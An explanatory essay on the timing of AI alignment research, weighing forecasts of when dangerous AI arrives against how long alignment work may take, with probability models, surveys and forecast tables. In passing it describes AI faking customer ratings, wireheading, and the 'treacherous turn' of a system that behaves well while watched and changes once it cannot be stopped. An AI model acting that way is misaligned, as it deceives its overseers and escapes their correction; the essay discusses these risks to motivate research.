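# When to start AI alignment research: weighing the time left against the time the research takes

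## What is the timing argument for starting alignment research early?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. For example, if a company asks an AI system to raise its customer ratings because it wants happier customers, a system that fakes the ratings is misaligned. If somebody notices, they can switch the system off and try again. People who work on alignment worry about systems so capable that nobody could switch them off and try again, and they want alignment methods ready before anyone builds such a system.

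Alignment research has a deadline, but nobody knows when it falls or how long the research will take. The timing argument is about what to do given this uncertainty. In its simplest form, the argument is that the right time to start on a problem depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take, so a problem can need work today even if it is decades away.

### The terms

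Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays, but a single system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and most of their colleagues would come close.

The term AGI has no sharp boundary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids it in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, published in her newsletter *Rising Tide* in April 2025. She prefers "human-level AI" because it sounds vaguer and prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud, but as the mist thickens around them they may not agree on when they entered it.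 What matters for timing is when AI that would be dangerous if misaligned will arrive. Ord accordingly forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

A person's "timeline" is their estimate of how long it will be until a particular kind of AI arrives. Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and then summarises the spread, often with a median and a credible interval. The median is the date with half of the probability before it and half after. A credible interval is a range that someone believes contains the true value with a stated probability. For example, if a commuter is 80% sure that a drive will take between 30 and 50 minutes, and thinks it equally likely to take more or less than 35 minutes, then 30 to 50 minutes is their 80% credible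 interval and 35 minutes is their median.

Ord's Forethought essay cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, of when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo said "4 years", almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years", a much narrower range than his forecast gives.

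### Aliens and asteroids

The best-known illustration of the timing argument comes from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted on this point by TIME, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30–50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply saying it is out of the office and will respond on its return. An earlier version appeared in May 2014, in an *Independent* article that Russell signed with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In that version, the aliens say they will arrive in "a few decades", and humanity tells them to call when they get here.

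Suppose aliens will certainly land in thirty years, the early end of Russell's range. People don't know what the aliens want or what would help, but hardly anyone would conclude that thinking about it can wait until year twenty-nine. So distance in time is not, by itself, a reason to do nothing. This conclusion is fairly modest, since someone could accept it and still think that the first ten years would be best spent building telescopes, with defences left until people know what they are defending against.

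Russell stated the principle behind the joke when he answered Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had likened worry about superintelligent AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), imagined astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, then fifty years away. Nobody would wait until 2068. There would be an emergency project at once, he wrote, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed." This adds something to the aliens case. Not knowing how long the work will take becomes a reason to begin, since anyone who waits is betting that it will be short. (Russell also thought Ng had picked the wrong Mars story. A closer match would be a plan to move the human race there with no thought for what people would breathe.)

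Neither case is quite like AI. Astronomers can calculate when the asteroid will arrive, and engineers know roughly how they would push it off course. With AI, both the date and the kind of solution are uncertain. People are also building the AI, so they might be able to postpone its arrival, which nobody can do with an asteroid.

People can want to start alignment research early without thinking AI is near, though critics have assumed otherwise. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of those who answered chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the result to show that few experts saw a threat. Russell had chosen that answer himself, and he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial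 Intelligence* (2016) that by the same logic we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review of the book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell as expecting superintelligent AI in about eighty years, and reads him as asking only for a few people to look into the problem. An early start is reasonable even on that timeline because Russell had little confidence in his estimate. He called the arrival of such AI inherently unpredictable, and thought it could come quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing.

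### The argument from 2014 to 2017

Others had by then written about when to start. In 2014 Ord argued that specific research on a distant risk may be worth much less early on than later, while work that builds up people, skills and a sense of direction is worth more the earlier it happens. In 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued for starting immediately. In 2017 Hanson argued for mostly waiting until people can see what the dangerous systems will look like. The same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, argued that people who wait for an undeniable signal to begin will never get one.

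Alexander's essay deserves more room, because he separated the part of the argument that depends on timing from the part that doesn't. In "No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work", on his blog Slate Star Codex, he broke the case for taking AI risk seriously into five steps and said how confident he was in them:

1. If humanity doesn't destroy itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI (over 95%).
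2. Progress will continue after that, and will eventually reach AI far above human level (over 95%).
3. Such AI will eventually overpower humanity to the point that our survival depends on whether its goals are aligned with ours (over 95%).
4. People can do useful research now that improves the chances of getting alignment right (around 50%).
5. Since they can start now, they probably should, because it would be unwise to leave the work until the need is clear and present (around 50%).

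Each of the first three steps contains the word "eventually" and gives no date, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 and someone who expects it in 2140 can both accept all three. The word "now" first appears in step 4. When Alexander had offered this list in an earlier discussion, nobody seriously challenged steps 1 to 3, but many commenters said there was no point in worrying yet. Some readers of the essay itself did dispute step 3, doubting that greater intelligence would bring so much power. They were disputing whether there is a problem at all, and their objection would apply equally in any year.

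Alexander didn't multiply his probabilities together. If he meant 50% for step 4, and 50% for step 5 given step 4, his full argument has a 21% to 25% chance of holding. If he meant 50% for the two steps together, the chance is 43% to 50%. Either way, one of the best-known advocates of an early start gave his full argument at most an even chance. He still recommended starting because of step 3. He argued that if survival is at stake, it would be strange not even to investigate whether anything could be done, and he noted that Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times more from one boxing match than anyone had ever spent on AI risk.

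### Alexander's defence of steps 4 and 5

The commenters' best objection to step 4 was an analogy with computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, and alignment research done in 2015 might age just as badly.

Alexander answered that some problems affect very broad classes of minds, whatever their design. One is wireheading. People with electrodes in certain regions of the brain will press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else, and any system that learns by maximising a reward signal has a similar incentive to take control of the signal itself. A second problem affects agents that weigh outcomes by multiplying probability by payoff. A threat with a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and a trillion units at stake has an expected loss of 1,000 units, which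 outweighs a certain loss of 100. Anyone willing to make absurd threats can therefore control such an agent. The third problem is that a system may follow instructions too literally. If told to bring about world peace, it could do so by killing everyone.

Turing's locked box was advice specific to punch cards, whereas Alexander's problems involve reward and formal decision-making, and he thought it would be extraordinarily surprising if future AI used neither. This point deserves more weight than the examples themselves, because if the problems really are that general, researchers can study them without knowing the AI's design. The examples support step 4 less than Alexander suggests, because they show that people can spot problems early but not that early work improves the odds of solving them. However, he claimed only that early work could lay the groundwork, so that researchers understand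 the problems well enough not to waste time on the basics once the engineering begins.

For step 5 he had to explain why later researchers, with better knowledge of the real systems, couldn't handle the job alone. He gave three reasons:

- **The treacherous turn.** This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a system that behaves well while people can stop it and changes once they can't. Tests on weaker systems would then mislead the people running them.
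- **Hard takeoff.** AI might go from human level to far beyond it in days or months, which would leave no time to study the first human-level system.
- **Ordinary lack of time.** A survey of AI researchers by Bostrom and Vincent Müller had a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, 25 years away. Philosophers had by then spent 345 years on Pascal's Wager, a relative of the absurd-threat problem, without a fully general solution.

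Only the last of these compares the time left with the time the work needs, and the comparison is shaky because those 345 years were not spent in concentrated effort by people with a deadline. Alexander also warned that problems can be harder than they look, recalling that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference gave themselves two months to teach computers human language. But those researchers underestimated the difficulty of building AI. If their mistake is typical, AI may also arrive later than forecasters expect, which would give alignment researchers some extra time.

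### When "long" came to mean what "short" had meant

Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, people with "short timelines" said that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and that preparations could take years or decades, so work should begin right away. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years or so, and preferred to work on the problems of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. She thinks both positions were perfectly sensible. The burden of proof lay with the first group, and she cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

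Forecasts for human-level AI have since moved closer. In his Forethought essay, Ord summarizes Toner's observation that "short" used to mean something like 10 to 20 years, and that many staunch proponents of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. As an example of a long timeline, he cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. At the short end, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. A commenter on Toner's essay objected that long timelines have shortened mainly among people Toner knows in tech circles. The objection is fair, and the old argument about whether to start may well continue outside those circles.

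The old case for starting alignment research early was that even if AI was 10 to 20 years away, preparing for it might take at least that long. Many people now considered to have long timelines expect AI within that same span, so anyone who accepted the old argument has to favor starting, whether short or long timelines are right. People who objected for other reasons, such as that nobody yet knew what to study, needn't change their minds because of a forecast. For everyone else, the question becomes whether research actually started early enough.

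A rough calculation shows how much the timing argument depends on the forecast and on how long the research takes. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors saw little serious research outside four non-profit institutes, so 2014 can serve as the starting year. Ord, writing the same year, used survey medians of 2040 for AI experts in general and 2050 for leading researchers, and expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI. His 2026 median for AI capable of taking over is 2038, which would leave 24 years from the start. Kokotajlo's date of 2030, for a somewhat different kind of AI, would leave 16. If alignment needs thirty years of work, a project that looked roughly on schedule in 2014 now looks 6 to 14 years late. If it needs ten, starting in 2014 left years to spare, provided that enough people were doing the work.

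## What must be true of the two estimates for the starting date to matter?

Whether the starting date matters depends on how the range of estimates for when the AI arrives compares with the range for how long the research takes. Sums like these would be easy with a single number for each, but people only have ranges, some of them very wide.

The time remaining, T, is the number of years from now until the arrival of AI that would be dangerous if misaligned. The research duration, D, is the number of years from the start of serious work until alignment methods are good enough for that AI. The slack, T − D, is how long people could put off the start and still finish in time. If the AI is 30 years away and the research takes 20, the slack is 10 years. If the research takes 40, the slack is −10 years, and research started now would finish 10 years after the AI arrives.

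In this notation, the timing argument seems to reduce to the statement that the credible intervals for T and D must overlap. This could mean that a delay matters only if the ranges overlap, or that we know so little that any ranges that reflect our uncertainty will overlap.

### A condition, or a claim about evidence

Suppose a student has to write an essay that will take her two to four days. If it's due in a month, she loses nothing by starting tomorrow instead of today. If it's due in an hour, she also loses nothing by waiting, because she can't finish it anyway. Her starting time matters when the essay might take about as long as she has left. This condition is close to common sense and doesn't depend on any fact about AI, so someone who thinks alignment research can wait for decades can accept it.

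The claim about evidence is more ambitious. If people know so little about T and D that any honest range for one overlaps any honest range for the other, perhaps nobody can be confident that a later start would leave enough time. The claim could be false, or true today and false in twenty years. Astronomers would know T almost to the day for Russell's asteroid, and engineers who had already deflected a dozen asteroids would have a good idea of D, so the honest ranges for T and D could be far apart.

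The overlap claim is reconstructed from points that writers on alignment have made, mostly in passing. *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, is an abridged transcript of a talk that Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in May 2016. He told his audience not to put off the thinking, because this kind of work is slow. If a textbook prints an equation and then a slightly modified version with a citation from ten years later, he said, the modification took ten years. He said he would be "ecstatic" to learn that AI was eighty years away, since that would leave a reasonable amount of time to get started on the basic theory. He seems to suspect that D is the larger of the two, rather than to think that the ranges overlap.

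In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google while running MIRI, Nate Soares (2017) advised doing the legwork "as early as possible". He also gave a reason to distrust a long estimate of T. A large company could buy a promising startup and give it huge numbers of chips, and problems that had looked as if they might be relevant in a decade would then need solving within a year.

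The essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to the claim about evidence. It argues that smarter-than-human AI could already merit serious concern even if it is a century or more away, because we don't know how long it will take to work out how to give an AI ethical goals. It credits this point to a TED talk by the writer Sam Harris. A century is a safe margin only if we know that the research will take less time than that.

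### How much a delay costs

Suppose people put off the start by s years. The research then finishes s + D years from now, which is in time if s + D is no more than T. In other words, the slack has to be at least s:

chance of finishing in time = P(T − D ≥ s)

A short further delay changes the outcome only in futures where the slack is barely more than s. The loss from that delay is therefore roughly the probability density of the slack at s, per year, multiplied by the length of the delay in years.

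Suppose someone expects AI in 30 years, give or take 10, and expects the research to take 20 years, give or take 8. Both estimates are normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and "give or take" means one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-in-three chance of falling within that range. Assume for now that the estimates are independent, meaning that learning the true value of one wouldn't change the estimate of the other. The slack is then also normally distributed, with a mean of 30 − 20 = 10 years and a standard deviation of √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8 years.

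If the research starts immediately, it has about a 78% chance of finishing in time. A five-year delay lowers that to 65%, and a ten-year delay to 50%. In 22 of every hundred possible futures, the research is late even if it starts today, and in 65 it is in time even after a five-year delay. In the other 13, it is in time if it starts today but late if it starts five years from now.

At first, each year of delay lowers the chance of finishing the research in time by about 2.3 percentage points. The yearly drop reaches a peak of 3.1 points after ten years of delay, then shrinks because fewer futures remain in which the research could still have been finished in time.

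In this example, waiting reduces the chance of success less when the estimates are more uncertain. If both standard deviations are half as large (T at 30 ± 5, D at 20 ± 4), the chance of success falls from 94% to 78% with a five-year delay and to 50% with a ten-year delay. The ten-year delay now lowers it by 44 percentage points, compared with 28 with the original standard deviations. A person who is less sure of both numbers starts with a lower chance of success but has less to lose by waiting, because more of the outcome depends on things they can't control.

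### When the research is surely shorter, or surely longer

Now suppose that AI is 60 years away, give or take 5, and that the research takes 10 years, give or take 3. The slack is 50 years, give or take 5.8, and a five-year delay lowers the chance of finishing the research before AI arrives by far less than one in a billion. Even a 35-year delay lowers it by only about half a percentage point, but the next fifteen years of delay lower it by more than 49 points. A delay therefore has little effect only while it is comfortably shorter than the gap between the ranges. To account for this, the condition should compare the range for T with the range for s + D, the date when the delayed research would finish. A delay matters if these ranges overlap, and people who keep postponing the start will eventually make them overlap.

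If the two estimates were swapped, so that AI was 10 years away and the research took 60, the chance of finishing in time would be practically zero whenever people started. If finishing in time is all that counts, they would then have little reason to start the research and no reason to hurry.

People who think they are in this position tend to focus on T. The post *AGI x-risk timelines* argues that the deadline for alignment should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median date. *AI Risk timelines*, a later version of the argument, puts the 10% date in 2026 and assumes that nobody will solve alignment this year. Its deadline is for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. A contributor to the forum thread *When you plan according to your AI timelines should you put* guesses that in over 80% of the worlds where people succeed in building aligned AGI,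 they will first have gained more than five extra years. They might do this by agreeing to hold off, or by using a limited AI to negotiate for more time.

The 10% rule is a decent rule of thumb, but it can be too lenient. If people knew exactly how long the research would take, research that ended on the 10% date would have a 90% chance of being in time. With T at 30 ± 10, that date is about 17 years away, so by this rule someone who expects the research to take 20 years is about three years late. But D is also uncertain, and with a spread of ± 8, a 90% chance of finishing in time would have required starting more than six years ago.

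### What a bare overlap tells us

Suppose the 90% interval for T begins exactly where the 90% interval for D ends. Each end of a 90% interval on a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, so the two means are 1.645 × (σ_T + σ_D) apart, where σ_T and σ_D are the standard deviations of T and D. The standard deviation of the slack is √(σ_T² + σ_D²), which is smaller than σ_T + σ_D because independent errors partly cancel.

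If the two spreads are equal, the average slack is 2.33 standard deviations above zero, and the chance that the research outlasts the time left is about 1%. If one spread is much larger than the other, the chance rises towards 5%. So a person whose intervals barely overlap can still be 95% to 99% confident that starting immediately is early enough.

Knowing whether the 90% intervals overlap also doesn't tell anyone how much a delay would lower the chance of success. Suppose two forecasters each have an interval for the research time, D, that ends just where their interval for the time left, T, begins. The first has standard deviations of 10 years on both quantities, and the second has standard deviations of 2 years. Both have a 99% chance of success if work starts now, but after a five-year delay the first forecaster's chance is still about 98%, while the second's is 71%. If D's interval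 instead begins where T's ends, the chance of success is only about 1% even if work starts now, so a delay can lower it by at most about one percentage point.

This spoils the claim about evidence as I've worded it in slogan form.

A person's ranges for the time left and the time the research takes can overlap even if that person is very confident that starting in a few years would be soon enough. To conclude that nobody can be confident of this, one has to show that the slack, which is the time left minus the time the research takes, might well be shorter than the delay.

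### How wide the honest ranges are

A wide range for T isn't hard to defend. Ord, whose median is 2038, told Robert Wiblin that he can't rule out AI capable of taking over the world within nine months. MIRI's staff write in *The Problem* that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human in the next year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A range for T that begins almost immediately will overlap any range for D, unless D's range begins after T's ends.

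Not everyone accepts that an honest range for T has to begin so soon. *The basic argument for AI safety* holds that we can't be confident AI is more than a decade away, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of its arriving within five years. A commenter replies that without evidence the chance should be much lower, because any particular decade, out of all possible decades, has far less than a 1% chance of being the one in which superintelligent AI arrives. The commenter sees little evidence to raise that chance. If the commenter is right, there is less than a 5% chance of such AI in the next fifty years, and for someone who expects the research to take ten or twenty years, the two ranges don't overlap.

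The reply is right that the overlap between the two estimates depends on what a person believes before looking at the evidence. But the same reasoning would have ruled out almost any invention in the decade before it appeared. It also requires dismissing a lot of evidence, because even the long timelines have shortened considerably.

There is less evidence about D, because nobody has ever finished a project of this kind. If the research might take five years or two hundred, nobody can be confident that waiting is safe or that starting today is soon enough.

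### If AI could arrive in any year

If T is normally distributed at 30 ± 10 years, there is only about a 2% chance that AI arrives in the first ten years. Real forecasts needn't include an early period when arrival is so unlikely, and Ord's doesn't, since he can't rule out AI arriving in the next nine months.

A simple alternative is to assume that AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving each year. Suppose the rate is 3% a year and the research takes exactly 20 years. If the research starts now, the chance that it finishes before AI arrives is e^(−0.03 × 20), or about 55%. If it starts five years from now, it finishes in 25 years, and the chance falls to 47%.

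With a constant rate, a five-year delay lowers the chance of success by 14% of its original value, however long the research takes. If the research needs five years, the chance falls 12 percentage points, from 86% to 74%. If it needs fifty, the chance falls 3 points, from 22% to 19%. So the delay lowers the chance by more percentage points when the research is short. In the essay example, by contrast, the student with a short essay could safely wait because she knew that her deadline was a month away, whereas AI might arrive during the delay.

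A constant rate is probably too pessimistic about the near future if several things still have to happen before AI arrives. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* suggests starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for a fixed number of steps when each step has a constant yearly chance of happening once the previous one is done. The paper stresses that any numbers would be little better than guesses.

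Suppose that AI needs three such steps, each at a rate of 9% a year. The average wait is 33 years, the same as for a single step at 3%. For research that takes five years, a five-year delay now lowers the chance of success from 99% to 94%, a loss of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 in the single-step model. For research that takes twenty years, the same delay lowers it from 73% to 61%, a loss of 12 points, compared with 8. Two people can therefore agree about when AI will come on average and still disagree about how much a delay lowers the chance of success.

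### If AGI and alignment are hard for the same reasons

T and D probably aren't independent, although we have assumed so far that they are. Both may depend on the same missing understanding of how intelligence works. If that understanding is hard to reach, AI and alignment will both come late, which would make T and D positively correlated.

The correlation could also be negative. Soares points out that natural selection produced the human brain by blind hill-climbing, so people might build general intelligence by brute force without understanding it. He expects that a system built this way would have goals that match its developers' intentions in training and diverge from them elsewhere. In that case the quickest route to AI would also make alignment harder, so a short T would go with a long D.

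The table reuses the first example (T at 30 ± 10, D at 20 ± 8) and varies only the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when T and D are independent.

| Correlation between T and D | Start now | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| 0 | 78% | 65% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 71% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 80% | 50% |

A positive correlation raises the chance of success here, because a long research project tends to come with a long time to do it in. It also makes a delay reduce that chance by more, even though the ranges for T and D, and their overlap, are the same in every row. In the extreme case where the research always takes exactly ten years less than the AI takes to arrive, the two ranges could overlap almost completely and a nine-year delay would still not reduce the chance of success.

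When the average slack is negative, a positive correlation between T and D lowers the chance of success. With T at 20 ± 10, D at 30 ± 8 and an immediate start, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the chance from 22% to 14%. So the argument that the two problems are hard for the same reasons is reassuring only to someone who already thinks the research will probably take less time than is left.

### If unfinished research still helps

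The model assumes that alignment research helps only if it is finished by the time the AI arrives. This is hard to believe, because it implies research that is 95% complete would be worth no more than research nobody began.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that alignment research reduces risk gradually. It guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, which the paper calls very uncertain, the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

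Suppose that AI arrives after 30 years and the research is certain to take longer. If the research helps only once it is finished, delaying the start makes no difference. If partial progress counts, starting immediately reduces the risk to 20%, while starting five years later reduces it only to 25%. The starting date then matters even though D is certainly longer than T, so the overlap condition holds only if unfinished research is worthless.

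Five points may be too many, however. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gets a straight line by guessing that several effects roughly cancel. Returns diminish as researchers solve the easier problems, but the work becomes more relevant as AI gets closer and researchers become more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. These effects don't cancel for research that starts late, even if they do for research that starts immediately.

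Suppose that the relevance of a year's work grows in proportion to its distance from now, and that progress is proportional to the square root of all the relevant work done so far. With an immediate start, the risk still falls by one point a year and reaches 20% after 30 years. But a five-year delay now leaves the risk at 20.4% instead of 25%, because the five lost years were the least relevant ones and losing some work matters less when the total is large. This version assumes that early work doesn't make later work more productive, which people who want an early start deny.

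Alignment research may also be many projects with different endpoints. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that building a robust AI safety ecosystem in China will probably take a long time, whereas detailed plans for using techniques that are ready today are most valuable if AI is close. Each of these projects has its own D and therefore its own slack. Someone might reasonably think that one can wait five years and the other should have started long ago, so a single starting date for "alignment research" can hide most of the decisions.

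### If some of the research needs the real systems

The model also assumes that researchers can do all their work as early as they like, but some of it may require systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Suppose that AI arrives in 30 years, that systems similar enough to study appear in year 22, and that the research consists of 12 years of theory followed by 6 years of experiments on those systems. If the theorists start now, they finish in year 12, wait ten years for the systems to appear, and complete the research in year 28. If they start ten years later, they still complete it in year 28. If they start twelve years later, they complete it in year 30, just as AI arrives.

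If the experiments take 10 years, the research can't finish before year 32, no matter when the theory began. An earlier start would then help only if the theory shortened the experiments or influenced what people built. Soares gives this influence as a reason for doing some of the work early, since some directions in AI research may lead to systems that are much easier to align than others.

In the extreme case, researchers can't finish alignment until after someone has built the dangerous AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares this case to nuclear fusion, which people used in the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still can't control well enough to generate electricity. If alignment is like that, D is necessarily longer than T, and more years of theory beforehand would not be enough to change that.

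## How much time is left, and how far can the forecasts be trusted?

The calculations so far have assumed that T, the time remaining, is known. Estimates of T come from surveys and from a few people who publish their own forecasts, and they depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

### The surveys behind the early argument

The medians of 2040 and 2050 that Ord used in 2014 came from the survey by Müller and Bostrom that Alexander also cited. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were from the group of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, whose median was 2050. The largest group, with 72 respondents, came from a conference on AGI. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the AGI groups gave the earliest dates, as one would expect, because people who think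 AGI is a century away have little reason to attend a conference about building it.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed a broader group: 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked most of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years. They asked the others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% after 122 years. (Counting from 2017, when the paper came out, rather than from the survey in 2016, the figures are 44 and 121.)

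These answers are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations could come before that point, but not 77 years after it.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which gives the plain medians, shows the same problem. The median time until an even chance was 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all occupations. The median chance within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. Even for tasks alone, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

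Part of the first gap may come from jobs that people want a human to do. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, suggests priests as an example, and respondents were told to ignore such advantages when answering the question about tasks. But the question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automating every occupation look harder. In *SSC Journal Club*, Alexander wondered which job could take another forty years to automate once machines could do AI research, and he suspected that respondents hadn't fully understood the question.

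The simplest explanation is that most respondents had no settled forecast and made one up when they saw the question. This is a serious problem for the timing argument. If alignment research takes 50 years, someone who uses the survey's 45-year figure will think the work is already five years late, while someone who uses its 122-year figure will think it can wait until the 2080s. The two forecasts are closer in years at the 10% probability mark, which they reach after 9 and 20 years respectively.

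The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations remained when the survey was repeated. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the date for all tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, while the date for all occupations moved from 2138 to 2164 and then 2116. The date for all tasks therefore came 13 years closer in a single year, the one in which ChatGPT appeared. The researchers' forecasts that can already be checked have tended to be too late. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, but that it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

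### What forecasters say now

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

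The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mainly forecasts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". This milestone is reached once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, gives median forecasts from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. In August the group added a forecast by Brendan Halstead.

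Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, defines AGI by four conditions. 80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict, because it includes robotics, and too lax, because a system could satisfy it without being able to do most remote jobs.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Even chance by | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
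| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it, assuming that it comes before 2100 | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI on the four-part definition | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 | |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
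| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10% by 2027, 10% beyond 25 years |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 10% within 3 years, 10% beyond 100 years |

The even-chance dates run from 2028 to 2050, but they aren't directly comparable. The panel's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Given the 80% chance that it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. An automated coder may also arrive well before any AI that is dangerous if misaligned. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that AI developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so any slowdown would make the real dates later.

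Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours reports on two groups that used the Metaculus definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts accounts for some of the difference, but Samotsvety's members were also more interested in AI, had thought much harder about it, and were probably already more inclined to take it seriously.

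The forecast dates have also moved in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the forecasters it tracked pushed their dates back during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 brought them forward. Anyone who rescheduled their research after each shift would have changed plans twice in about sixteen months.

There is some reason to think the panel's experts underestimate the pace of AI progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours. However, this is evidence only about coding in 2026. Experts can underestimate that and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate.

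### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks people should stop trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct. In the Forethought essay, he argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people calls for a broad distribution, because a person with a narrow forecast has to believe that almost none of those who disagree see things more clearly. Among equals, the other person should see more clearly about half the time. He adds that many of the experts are themselves very unsure.

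Ord uses Kokotajlo as his main example because Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance that the AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

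*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, each expert's own uncertainty made up about half of the total variation, and disagreement between experts made up the rest. If variation here means variance, the spread of the whole panel is √2 times that of a typical member, so an expert who gave every other panelist's view as much weight as their own would have to widen their forecast by about 40%.

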